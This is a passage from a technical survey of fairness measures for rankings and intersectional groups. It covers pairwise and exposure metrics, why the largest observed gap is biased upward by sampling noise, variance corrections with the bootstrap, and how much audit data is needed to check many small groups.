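*MANI-Rank* (Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison, 2022) instead compares candidates two at a time. For each group, it takes every pair of one member and one non-member and calculates the share in which the member ranks higher. This share is 1 if the whole group is at the top, 0 if it is at the bottom and 0.5 at parity, whatever the group's size.

They then compute the largest difference between any two groups, for each attribute and for the full combinations of attributes. A ranking passes if none of these differences exceeds a chosen limit. This is the max–min difference applied to pairwise rates, so a group of three people counts as much as a group of 3,000.

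The team designed the measure for merging several people's rankings into one. They tested it on three rankings of 200 students, based on their scores in mathematics, reading and writing. The scores come from a website of generated data, although the paper presents the case as real. The table compares an ordinary merged ranking with one that limits every gap to 0.05.

| Largest gap by | Ordinary merged ranking | With a limit of 0.05 |
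|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Subsidised lunch | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Race | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| All combinations | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The combined groups have a larger gap than any single attribute, but they are also small. Two genders, two lunch categories and five races make 20 groups, with an average of ten students each. If the groups were equal in size and the order random, the largest gap would still average about 0.35, so much of the 0.52 gap could be due to chance.

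In simulations with 90 candidates, three genders and five races, limiting only the gaps for gender and race left a much larger gap between combinations. Limiting only the gap between combinations left the gender gap above the limit. The second result could not occur with selection rates, but pairwise rates work differently because pairs within a group do not count. A group's pairwise rate equals

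½ + (m − (n − 1)/2) / (n − g),

where n is the number of candidates, g is the group's size and m is the average number of candidates ranked below its members. The denominator shrinks as the group grows, so the same average position produces a larger deviation in a larger group. In the simulations, each combination had six members and each gender 30, which makes the deviation 84/60 = 1.4 times as large for a gender. A gap of 0.10 between combinations can therefore become a gap of 0.14 between genders. Cachel and colleagues conclude that a developer has to constrain every attribute and combination that matters.

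A group with one member can have any pairwise rate from 0 to 1, and an empty group has no rate. The definition also assumes that everyone's attributes are known. If some people's attributes are missing, the evaluator has to leave them out or add an "unknown" category, which could then set the maximum.

Pairwise rates also don't reflect how much attention each position gets. Moving C's two applicants from the top of the lender's first 20 to the bottom reverses 36 of the 12.75 million pairs between C and everyone else. C's pairwise rate changes by 0.000003, while its share of exposure falls from 23.2% to 6.5%. Cachel and colleagues argue that the entire ranking matters in many applications, such as scholarships where a slightly lower place means less money, but exposure is more informative for a recruiter who reads only the first page.

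Beutel et al. and Narasimhan et al. instead count only pairs in which one item is more relevant than the other, and calculate how often the more relevant item ranks higher. This gives a separate accuracy for each ordered pair of groups. With five groups there are 20 accuracies, so an evaluator still has to choose between reporting their average and their largest gap.

### Where the measures disagree

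Kuhlman and colleagues compared top-k, exposure and pairwise measures for a single protected group. They assumed that a favoured group becomes steadily less common further down the ranking, and a disadvantaged one steadily more common. They proved that, under this assumption, most of the measures reach their minimum at the same point. Most also rise and fall together, so a developer who improves one improves the others. Skew is the main exception because it is negative for an under-represented group.

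The measures still differ in how serious they make a disparity look. When the protected group made up 20% of candidates and was completely disadvantaged, the pairwise measure reached its maximum, while the exposure measure and two of the top-k measures reached only about half of theirs. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend the pairwise measure for reporting disparities, especially those affecting a minority. They also tested their assumption on about 90 experts' weekly rankings of American football quarterbacks, grouped by conference. The data were consistent with it in 10 of 15 weeks.

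Raj and Ekstrand found much less agreement on real search and recommendation data. Their early version used four datasets:

| Dataset | Systems | Searches or users | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodReads book recommendations | 4 | 5,000 | author's gender |
| TREC 2019, re-ranking scholarly articles | 14 | 500 | economic development of authors' countries |
| TREC 2020, re-ranking scholarly articles | 23 | 195 | same |
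| TREC 2020, searching for scholarly articles | 5 | 189 | same |

The measures often ranked the systems differently, and two measures that gave similar orders on one dataset often gave different orders on another. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only measures that ignore relevance. Raj and Ekstrand also included measures that use relevance, and their measures had different targets and position weights. Two of the datasets had so few systems that their correlations are unreliable. With four systems, reversing the order of one pair changes Kendall's tau, the rank correlation they used, by about 0.33.

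Several measures also failed on some rankings. The exposed utility ratio approaches infinity as the number of retrieved items from the majority group falls to zero, and both utility ratios can be infinite or undefined when a group has no relevant items. Raj and Ekstrand dropped Yang and Stoyanovich's measures from the comparison because missing labels and unusual cases caused too many failures. For example, a list with fewer than ten labelled items scores as perfectly fair under those measures.

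The final paper, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), replaced the ratios with smoothed logarithms, which stay finite, and added tests of how much the results depend on each measure's settings. Almost every measure was sensitive to the assumed chance that a reader stops after each item, and the realized utility ratio was extremely sensitive. In the early version, the measures that agreed most consistently were expected exposure loss and AWRF with an equal target. In the final one, Raj and Ekstrand instead name AWRF and FAIR, which tests whether a group is significantly under-represented in each top k. AWRF is their main recommendation for single rankings, largely because it allows several groups and partial membership.

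### Language models as rankers

Search systems increasingly use language models as rerankers, which reorder an initial list of results. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) compares rerankers that reason before ordering the results with ones that do not. It uses the TREC Fair Ranking data and measures fairness with AWRF and relevance with nDCG. nDCG is the sum of relevance weighted by position, divided by the best possible total. The paper also uses the track's combined score, AWRF × nDCG.

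The two parts of the score need separate attention because a run can lead on the combined score while distributing exposure less fairly than some of its competitors. In 2022, seven of the 27 runs had a higher AWRF than the winner. The combined score depended more on relevance than on fairness, because the highest nDCG was 40% above the lowest, while the highest AWRF was only 19% above the lowest. Two runs with identical results had the highest AWRF, 0.525, and one of them, judging by its name, ranked articles by relevance alone.

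## Why does the largest observed gap overstate the true one?

Most of the calculations so far have treated each group's observed rate as its true rate. But observed rates contain chance errors, and these do not cancel out in a summary of disparities. If a classifier works equally well for two groups, a chance error in either direction, in either group, can create a gap between their observed rates.

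Lum and colleagues showed that common summary measures are therefore biased upward, meaning that their average over many samples is higher than the true value. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) explains that an individual group's observed rate is right on average, but its typical error grows as the group shrinks. In that paper's diabetes data, almost half of the intersectional groups had fewer than 25 members.

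### A hundred groups with the same accuracy

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and an evaluator tests it on 50 people from each. The standard error of each group's accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057.

Most groups will be within one or two standard errors of 0.8, but with 100 groups a few will be further away. On average, the most extreme group is about 2.7 standard errors from 0.8, so the maximum deviation is about 0.155. The lowest observed accuracy averages about 0.65 and the highest about 0.93, so the max–min difference is about 0.28. The true value of both measures is zero, so these gaps are entirely due to chance.

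### Why the errors do not cancel

Lum and colleagues prove the bias with Jensen's inequality. It states that, for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex. Let Y(k) be group k's observed rate, μ(k) its true rate, and Ȳ and μ̄ the unweighted means of the observed and true rates. Then, writing E for the average over repeated samples,

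E|Y(k) − Ȳ| ≥ |E[Y(k) − Ȳ]| = |μ(k) − μ̄|.

For example, suppose a group's true rate equals the mean, but its observed rate is 0.06 too high in half of all samples and 0.06 too low in the other half. Its average deviation is zero, but its average absolute deviation is 0.06. Averaging the inequality over all groups shows that the mean absolute deviation is biased upwards. In the example with 100 groups, the mean absolute deviation is about 0.045 on average, and adding more groups of 50 would not reduce it, because no term in the average can be negative.

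The maximum deviation involves another step:

E[max |Y(k) − Ȳ|] ≥ max E|Y(k) − Ȳ| ≥ max |μ(k) − μ̄|.

The first inequality holds because the largest deviation in a sample is at least as large as the deviation of any group chosen beforehand. The second again follows from Jensen's inequality. In the example, taking absolute values accounts for 0.045 of the bias, and picking the most extreme of 100 groups raises the bias to 0.155.

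The size of the bias depends on how close the other groups' deviations are to the largest one. In the lender example, group E's selection rate is 0.30 below average, with a standard error of 0.04, and the next-largest deviation is 0.10, for group C. Chance would almost never make another group's deviation the largest or move E above the average. Both inequalities are therefore almost equalities, and the 0.30 figure has almost no upward bias. It can still be several percentage points too high or too low.

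### The exact bias of the variance

The inequality gives only the direction of the bias for the maximum and mean absolute deviations, but Lum and colleagues derive its exact size for the variance of the group rates. Let K be the number of groups and σ(k) the standard error of group k's rate. The average of Y(k)² is μ(k)² + σ(k)².

1. The sum of the squared rates averages Σμ(k)² + Σσ(k)².
2. The variance formula subtracts KȲ² from this sum. If the groups' errors are independent, KȲ² averages Kμ̄² + (1/K)Σσ(k)².
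3. The difference is Σ[μ(k) − μ̄]² + [(K − 1)/K]Σσ(k)². Dividing by K − 1 gives

average observed variance = true variance + average of the σ(k)².

The bias is the average squared standard error. With 100 groups of 50, it is 0.057² = 0.0032, and all of the observed variance is noise because the true variance is zero. The independence assumption in step 2 is reasonable when each person belongs to one group, but it fails when groups overlap, such as all women and all women over 60.

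### Why more categories look more unequal

Lum and colleagues tested the other measures by simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and spaced the groups' true performance equally between a lower bound and 0.9. They tried several lower bounds, including 0.9 itself, which makes all groups perform equally. For each setting, they generated 1,000 datasets and compared the average of each summary measure with its true value.

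All six measures came out too high: the max–min difference, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the maximum deviation, the mean absolute deviation, the variance, and the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The bias grew with the number of groups because the same 5,000 people were split into smaller groups. If the true rate is 0.9 in every group, chance alone produces a maximum deviation of about 0.013 with five groups of 1,000 and about 0.16 with 150 groups of 33.

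This overstatement can mislead an evaluator who compares attributes. In one example, a spam classifier is tested across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If 5,000 test cases divide evenly both ways and the classifier is equally accurate for everyone, the observed variance in accuracy across languages will average 2.7 times the variance across age groups (40/15), and the maximum deviation will be about twice as large. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the classifier's accuracy depends on language.

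Combining attributes has the same effect, because each additional yes-or-no attribute that splits every group in half doubles the average squared standard error. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) proves that under perfect fairness the variance of observed rates grows exponentially as attributes are added, and proposes judging the observed variance against this exponential law.

When group sizes are unequal, the number of categories is an unreliable guide to the bias. If the 100 groups in the earlier example ranged from 10 to 90 people instead of having 50 each, with the same total number of people, the bias in the variance would rise from 0.0032 to about 0.0044. An attribute with a few categories, one of them tiny, can therefore have a larger bias than one with many similarly sized categories.

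It can be hard to separate real disparities from sampling error. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited models that predict 16 diseases in synthetic patient data, and measured the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates. It averaged 0.27 for race, 0.51 for type of insurance, and 0.70 for the 14 combinations of race and insurance. Part of the 0.70 is real, because the synthetic data have built-in disparities. But the smallest combination had only about three patients with the disease, so the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect was 1.02, which is larger than the maximum possible difference of 1.

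Lum and colleagues also point out that a developer who retrains a model to remove a gap that does not exist will probably make the model less accurate for everyone.

### The corrected variance

Because the bias of the variance is known, an evaluator can subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of the estimated σ(k)².

The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular in meta-analysis for estimating how much results differ between studies. For a selection rate or accuracy Y based on n people, the usual estimate of the squared standard error is Y(1 − Y)/n. The next table applies this to the lender.

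| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Estimated squared standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.00005 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.52 | 0.00008 |
| C | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.00016 |
| D | 400 | 0.55 | 0.00062 |
| E | 100 | 0.20 | 0.00160 |
| Average | | | 0.00050 |

The observed variance is 0.0210, and the corrected variance is 0.0205. Noise accounts for about 2% of the observed variance, and nearly two thirds of the correction comes from group E. If the lender had a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the correction would be ten times as large. The corrected variance would be 0.0160, and noise would account for about a quarter of the observed variance. The square root of the variance is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the rates. For the original lender, it is 0.145 before the correction and 0.143 after.

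Lum and colleagues checked the correction on four simulated cases, each with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 members each or ranged from 10 to 90 members. Their true performance was either 0.8 for every group, which gives a true variance of 0, or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives a true variance of 0.055. Across 1,000 repetitions, the corrected estimates were centred on the true values and the uncorrected ones were too high.

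When all groups are equal, roughly half of the corrected values are negative. Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing negative values with zero, which brings back a small upward bias.

The correction's other weakness is that it subtracts too little for very small groups. On average, Y(1 − Y)/n is only (n − 1)/n of the true squared standard error, which is 98% for a group of 50 but half for a group of two. For one person it is zero, because the observed rate is always 0 or 1, so the correction subtracts nothing for the groups with the noisiest rates. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n solves this for groups of two or more, but nothing can be done for a single person. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes a related problem in training, where a tiny group's estimated standard error falls towards zero, so its gap appears overwhelmingly significant and can dominate the adjustment.

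### Why the bootstrap adds a second layer of noise

A report should also give a range of plausible values. The bootstrap is a popular way to get one without special formulas. The evaluator draws many new samples from the existing data with replacement, so some people appear several times in a sample and others not at all. In the version Lum and colleagues use, each group keeps its original size. The evaluator calculates the summary measure for each sample, and the middle 95% of the results form the range.

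This works badly for the variance between groups, even with the correction. The observed rate Y already differs from the true rate μ by chance, and the resampled rate Y* differs from Y by chance again. The total variance of Y* is the sum of the two parts:

- the average variance from resampling, E[Y(1 − Y)/n] = μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²
- the variance of the original rate, μ(1 − μ)/n

The total variance is 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n², nearly twice the variance of the original rate, so the single correction removes only about half of it. With 100 groups of 50 and a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group, the observed variance in the bootstrap samples averages 0.0063. The correction reduces this to about 0.0033, although the true variance between groups is zero. The corrected values usually vary by only about 0.0008 around their centre across bootstrap samples, so the interval doesn't come near zero.

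Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the whole of the added variance. For each group in each bootstrap sample, their double correction uses

2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²,

averages this over the groups, and subtracts it from the variance of the resampled rates. In the example, this reduces 0.0063 to about 0.0003.

The next table shows how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions of the four simulated cases.

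| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the uncorrected intervals indicated a disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time when the groups differed. They contained it more often than that when the groups were equal, probably because an estimate that cannot fall below zero can miss a true value of zero only by being too high.

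For the lender, the double-corrected interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.03. It excludes zero, and most of its width comes from uncertainty about group E.

The simulations had 100 groups of at least ten people each, so they don't show how well the method works with groups of one or two, where the formula underestimates the noise.

### The Adult income data

Lum and colleagues also applied the method to the Adult dataset. They trained an income-prediction model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy was 87.3%. They compared eight age groups, five racial groups and the 40 combinations of age and race. The groups varied greatly in size. White people made up 86% of the test set, while American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%. The oldest age group, from 85 to 95, made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

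They calculated intervals for the variance of the selection rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate. The correction made the biggest difference for the true positive rate, which is based on even fewer cases because it includes only people who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both age and race, which would normally lead an evaluator to report a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

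An interval that includes zero doesn't establish that the model's true positive rate is the same for every group. The smallest groups have so few cases that the interval could include zero even if the model treated one group much worse than the others. We can conclude only that the data are insufficient to rule out equal rates.

The result also affects how to read later comparisons on the same dataset. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) ranked seven models on Adult by their disparities in true positive rate across ten combinations of sex and race. Each model was the fairest under at least one summary measure. They present this as evidence that the choice of measure matters, and their theoretical examples do show that. But they estimated the rates by simple counting, without allowing for chance error, so some of the disagreement between measures on Adult may be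 noise.

### What the corrected variance leaves unsolved

The correction applies to the variance, and subtracting the average squared standard error from a maximum deviation or a max–min difference would be wrong. This is a serious limitation because, as Monnier and colleagues found, most work on intersectional fairness uses the worst-case disparity as its summary. The variance also doesn't identify a group, so a developer who learns that the lender's corrected variance is 0.0205 still has to look at the individual rates to find that E is the problem.

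Like the mean absolute deviation, the variance can be small despite a large disparity affecting one group among many, even after the correction. Suppose there are a hundred groups of 50 people, and one has a selection rate of 0.20 while the rest have 0.50. The true variance is 0.0009, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.0008, so a 95% interval would normally include zero. Yet the disadvantaged group's rate is about five standard errors below the others. The maximum deviation would usually reveal this group, since chance alone would produce a largest deviation of about 0.19 among the rest.

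Lum and colleagues warn more generally that a small measured disparity does not guarantee a fair system. They compare declaring a system fair to declaring a computer system completely secure.

### Later work on the maximum

The maximum is harder to correct because its bias depends on the true rates, which the evaluator does not know. The bias is about 0.155 in the example with 100 equal groups and almost zero for the lender, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct both.

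*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* estimates how large the largest gap would be by chance if group membership made no difference. The evaluator shuffles the group labels, recalculates the largest gap, and repeats this many times. The "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the observed gap exceeds the shuffled gap by more than a chosen tolerance, so a high u-value indicates unfairness. In simulations with four groups, the estimated disparities were too high in small samples when there was little true unfairness, and approached the true value as the samples grew.

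Shuffling the lender's labels would give an average maximum deviation of about 0.045, far below the observed 0.30. Subtracting 0.045 from 0.30 would be a mistake, though, because the lender's maximum has almost no upward bias.

The paper applied the method to a model used to predict severe COVID-19 in 3,519 patients, divided into six groups by age and race. With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and maximum gaps indicated unfairness, but the variance of the gaps did not. The variance result is weak evidence of fairness because variances are in squared units. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, so the same tolerance is much more lenient for the variance than for the other two measures. The usual bootstrap fails when the true gap is close to zero, so the team estimated standard errors with a bootstrap that draws smaller samples, of about 1,000 patients.

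Outside fairness, statisticians have studied this problem as the "winner's curse", in which the treatment with the best result in a set of trials usually looks better than it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the term covers several different goals. For a disparity report, one goal is to estimate the largest true gap among all the groups, and another is to estimate the true gap of the group with the largest observed gap. The second quantity can't be larger than the first, so the largest observed gap overstates the second by at least as much as it overstates the first. A regulator asking how badly a model can treat any group needs the first, while a developer deciding whether to help the group with the largest observed gap needs the second.

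Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, construct an interval that is valid whether the leading group is far ahead or has many close rivals. The simplest safe approach is to make the intervals for all groups wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one contains its group's true value. With 100 groups, each interval must extend about 3.5 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which is wider than necessary when most groups had no realistic chance of coming first. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" tests each possible true value for the leading group and widens the interval mainly to allow for close rivals. The result is nearly as wide as the simple approach requires when there are many close rivals, and close to an ordinary interval when the leader is far ahead.

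Their method needs each estimate to be unbiased, so an evaluator should enter each group's shortfall below the average rather than its absolute deviation. With 100 equal groups, nearly every group's shortfall is close to the largest, and the interval for the largest would normally include zero. For the lender, no other group's shortfall is close to E's, so E's interval would be almost the same as the ordinary one, from about 0.22 to 0.38.

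Other methods bound many groups' disparities at once or change the summary. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) takes the first approach. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* takes the second, counting only the part of each group's gap that chance cannot plausibly explain and then averaging over all groups. When no gap is statistically clear, the score is zero. This avoids reporting noise as unfairness, but it errs toward understating gaps, because even a clear gap counts for less than its estimated size. For group E, a gap of 0.30 would count as about 0.22.

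## How much data does it take to check every group?

Correcting a summary for noise does not add information to the test set. With fewer than four people per group, as in the European audit, no formula can establish whether the groups' rates are equal. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much data any method would need.

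They call their summary max-gap fairness:

max over all groups g of |r(g) − r̄|, where r̄ = Σ w(g) × r(g).

The auditor chooses the weights w(g), which add up to 1. Using population shares as weights gives the maximum deviation from the population average, and using equal weights gives the maximum deviation from the unweighted mean.

The auditor's task in their analysis is deliberately easier than estimating the largest gap. The auditor only has to decide whether the gap is exactly zero or at least ε, and either answer is acceptable if the true gap lies in between. An auditor who can't do this can't estimate the gap accurately either.

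### One unusual group among many

The proof compares two hypothetical models tested on G groups of equal size. The first has a selection rate of 0.50 for every group. The second has the same rate for every group except one, whose rate is slightly above 0.50 + ε. Only members of that group help tell the models apart, and they make up about 1/G of a random sample. With 1,024 groups, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, too few to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 60%. To keep the number of people from that group constant, the sample has to grow in proportion to G.

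For a sample of n people, the proof shows that the chance of a wrong answer, averaged over the two cases, is at least

½ − ½ √(2[1 − (1 − 2ε²/G)ⁿ]).

Getting this down to 1% takes at least about 0.33 × G/ε² people. The table gives this minimum for two gap sizes. The last column is a separate calculation for a simple test that samples every group equally and flags any group whose rate is too far from 0.50. That test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a gap of 0.10.

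| Attributes | Groups | Minimum for a gap of 0.10 | Minimum for a gap of 0.05 | Simple test, gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes-or-no | 32 | 1,050 | 4,200 | 28,000 |
| Eight yes-or-no | 256 | 8,400 | 33,500 | 265,000 |
| Ten yes-or-no | 1,024 | 33,500 | 134,000 | 1.2 million |
| European audit | 2,592 | 85,000 | 339,000 | 3.1 million |

The simple test needs about 30 times as much data as the minimum, partly because the minimum is very optimistic. Its proof fixes the unusual group in advance, so the bound applies even to an auditor who already knows which group to check. For false negative rates, the figures count only people who are truly positive. If one applicant in ten defaults, a lender checking how often its model misses defaulters needs ten times as many applicants as the figures give.

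When group sizes differ, the smallest group determines how much data is needed. E makes up 1% of the lender's applicants, so checking the five groups takes at least as much data as the bound requires for 100 groups of equal size. To detect a gap of 0.10 in E, the simple test would need about 730 members of E, and so about 73,000 applicants. Detecting E's actual gap of 0.30 takes about 80 members, and E has 100.

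### Why size-weighted audits seem to need less

These figures appear to contradict Kearns and colleagues, who write that a dataset of order d/ε² is enough to estimate 2ᵈ averages to within ε. Ignoring constant factors, that is 4,000 people for ten attributes (d = 10) and ε = 0.05, or about four per group.

Both results are correct, but they concern different quantities. Kearns and colleagues estimate shares of the whole population, which are enough to calculate the size-weighted deviation. To recover a group's own deviation, the auditor must divide by the group's share s, which also divides the error by s. Keeping the resulting error within ε therefore requires estimating the size-weighted deviation to within s × ε, which increases the bound on the sample size by a factor of 1/s².

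| Group | Share | Precision needed in the score for ±0.05 in the deviation | Increase in the converted bound (1/s²) | Increase when counting members directly (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.025 | 4 times | 2 times |
| C | 15% | 0.0075 | 44 times | 7 times |
| E | 1% | 0.0005 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

For one of 1,024 equal groups, the converted bound is over 4 billion people. This is far too pessimistic because the theorem does not account for the smaller chance errors in small groups' scores. An auditor who collects enough members of each group needs a total sample that grows with 1/s. With G equal groups, that total is of order G/ε², in line with the lower bound. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give the same sample size for sampling every group directly, multiplied by a logarithm that depends on the required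 confidence.

### Averaging the gaps over a worst fraction

To reduce the requirement, Monteiro Paes and colleagues relax the summary. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a measure from finance, where it is the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes. Here the auditor chooses a fraction f, fills it with the groups that have the largest gaps, and averages those gaps by weight:

CVaR = (1/f) × the largest possible Σ w(g) × |r(g) − r̄| over sets of groups with a total weight of at most f.

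(The paper writes f as 1 − α.) The definition uses only whole groups, whereas CVaR in finance can include part of one. With population shares as weights, the lender's results are:

| Worst fraction f | CVaR, whole groups only | CVaR, splitting a group if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.036 | 0.036 |

At 1%, the fraction contains only E, so CVaR equals the maximum deviation. At 100%, CVaR is the average gap across all applicants. In between, the whole-group version can rise as the fraction grows. For example, C doesn't fit into the worst 10%, so D and E fill half of that fraction and the rest counts as zero. The two versions agree when whole groups fill the fraction exactly, which is easier to arrange with thousands of small groups than with five.

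CVaR depends on the group weights as well as the fraction. If each of the lender's groups has a weight of one fifth, group E alone makes up the worst 20%, and CVaR at that fraction is 0.238 instead of 0.10.

### A test that needs pairs of people

The test does not estimate CVaR itself. It uses the weighted variance of the group rates,

V = Σ w(g) × [r(g) − r̄]²,

which is zero when all rates are equal. If CVaR is at least ε, V is at least f × ε², because the average of squared gaps is never less than the square of the average gap. The test therefore reports a disparity when its estimate of V exceeds f × ε²/2, halfway between the two cases. For the lender, V is 0.0028. With f = 50% and ε = 0.05 the threshold is 0.0006, so a precise estimate would lead to a report of disparity. The error guarantee requires that no group weigh more than f, so with A at half the population the lender could not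 choose a smaller fraction.

Estimating V requires the square of each group's rate. If x of m sampled members were approved, the test uses

x(x − 1) / [m(m − 1)],

the share of pairs in which both people were approved. Its average is exactly r(g)². It equals the squared observed rate minus the noise correction from the previous section, with n − 1 as the divisor. Groups with fewer than two sampled members contribute nothing, and the estimate compensates by giving extra weight to groups that were unlikely to have two.

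Relying on pairs is what reduces the sample. Among n people there are about n²/2 pairs, and with G equal groups one pair in G belongs to the same group. With 1,024 groups, 100 people provide about five useful pairs and 1,000 people provide about 490. The number of people needed therefore grows with √G instead of G. For equal weights, and leaving out constants, the bound is

√G/(ε² f) + 1/(ε⁴ f²).

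Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, no test on random samples can improve on the square root. But the second term can cancel the advantage. For a gap of 0.10 in the worst tenth, that term is a million, compared with 100 × G for the unweighted maximum. By these formulas, the relaxation saves data only above about 11,000 groups for the worst tenth and about 440 for the worst half.

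When the weights differ, the auditor does best by sampling each group in proportion to w(g)^(2/3), which moderately oversamples small groups. For the lender, E would make up 3% of the sample instead of 1%, and A 41% instead of 50%. The first term of the bound then depends on an effective number of groups, the cube of Σ w(g)^(2/3), whose logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2/3. The effective number is G when the weights are equal and 3.5 for the lender's five groups.

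In a second design, the auditor selects groups with probabilities proportional to their weights and draws exactly two people from each selected group, which guarantees a pair from each. The bound on the sample size is then of order 1/(ε⁴ f²), whatever the number of groups. The auditor must be able to find two members of any group on request, and every group's weight must be below a small constant times ε⁴. For a gap of 0.10, even a constant of 1 would mean at least 10,000 groups. The constants in the proof are also so large that the bound is 25.6 billion people for the worst tenth and a 1% error.

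The method did much better than this in simulations. In one set of 1,024 equally common groups, a fifth had a selection rate of 0.05 and the rest had a rate of 0.50. Drawing pairs from chosen groups distinguished unfair models from fair ones almost perfectly with 100 people. No other design did so with 1,500. When group sizes were very unequal, sampling in proportion to w(g)^(2/3) worked best. These were easy cases, though, because about 200 groups had a severe disadvantage.

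Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate how many groups 50,000 people could cover if the auditor accepted a 45% chance of error. They report about 200,000 for the maximum gap and 39 million for CVaR in the worst tenth, although their printed formula gives about a billion for the latter. Testing is impossible above these limits, but it may also fail below them, since 50,000 people could not include even one member of each of 200,000 groups.

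### One badly treated group can pass

Suppose there are 1,000 groups of equal size, and a model approves nobody in one group and half the people in each of the others. The maximum deviation is 0.50, but CVaR for the worst tenth is less than 0.006. An auditor who draws pairs from 50 groups chosen at random has a 95% chance of missing the affected group.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook rare groups. They expect this to be uncommon in practice, but their experiments use only simulated data and do not test that expectation. They recommend using the smallest worst fraction that the available data allows. An auditor with a particular group in mind can do better by sampling that group directly. Detecting a gap of 0.10 with 1% error rates takes about 600 of its members, regardless of how many other groups there are.

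*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses a version of CVaR to compare how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional groups when its inputs change slightly. To reduce noise in small groups, it first pulls each group's average towards the average for everyone with the same true label. The average of a group of m people gets a weight of m/(m + λ), so with λ = 50 a group of ten gets a weight of one sixth. This also hides most of any real difference in a small group.

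### Estimating combinations from single attributes

Another way to save data is to estimate the gap between combinations from the gaps for single attributes, which involve much larger groups. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, do this for the largest log-ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome, the quantity that Foulds and colleagues call ε. They prove that, under two conditions, the log-ratio for full combinations is

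max over outcomes of (largest log-ratio for attribute 1 + largest log-ratio for attribute 2 + …).

The formula assumes that the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. In the gerrymandering example, only the first assumption holds, because everyone accepted is either a black man or a white woman. The formula therefore gives a log-ratio of zero when the true value is infinite.

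Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet both conditions. For yes-or-no decisions, both can hold exactly only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. The sum can still be a useful approximation. Suppose two independent attributes each divide the population in half, with selection rates of 0.60 and 0.40, and their effects are additive. The four combinations then have rates of 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30. The true ratio of highest to lowest is 2.33, and the formula gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

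For attributes that are not independent, they prove an upper bound by adding a penalty to the sum:

2√2 × s*/√δ.

Here s* measures the departure from the two conditions, and δ is the share of comparisons that may exceed the bound. Each comparison takes a random decision and two people who received it, then compares their groups' chances of that decision. With δ = 0.1, even a small s* of 0.1 adds 0.89 to the log-ratio, which multiplies the ratio by 2.4. The exemption also leaves out rare groups. In the lender example, only about 2% of comparisons involve E, so all of them could be exempt and the bound could hold whatever happened to E. The advantage is that the error in estimating s* depends on the total sample size instead of the number of people in each group.

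A better approximation merges some attributes. The algorithm starts with single attributes and tries merging each pair. It keeps the merger with the lowest s*, provided every resulting group has enough people with each decision, and repeats until no merger is possible. As the data grow, it eventually merges all the attributes, and the estimate approaches the true value.

Molina and Loiseau tested the approximation on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using a model that predicts poverty and 12 sets of eight protected attributes. With samples of up to 2,000 people, the approximation was reasonably close to the value for the full data, and merging attributes improved it. The upper bounds were loose. They also tried smoothing the rates with a small constant, but at 2,000 people the results depended mostly on the constant and hardly at all on the true disparity. The approximation is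 useful for a rough estimate when data are scarce, but it cannot rule out a gap that appears only in a combination of attributes.

### Deliberately oversampling small groups

An auditor who can choose whom to test can use stratified sampling, which means drawing a chosen number of people from each group rather than following the population's proportions. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) argues that, for two groups, an audit's size should be measured by the number of people drawn from each, and sets a minimum of order 1/ε² for each group.

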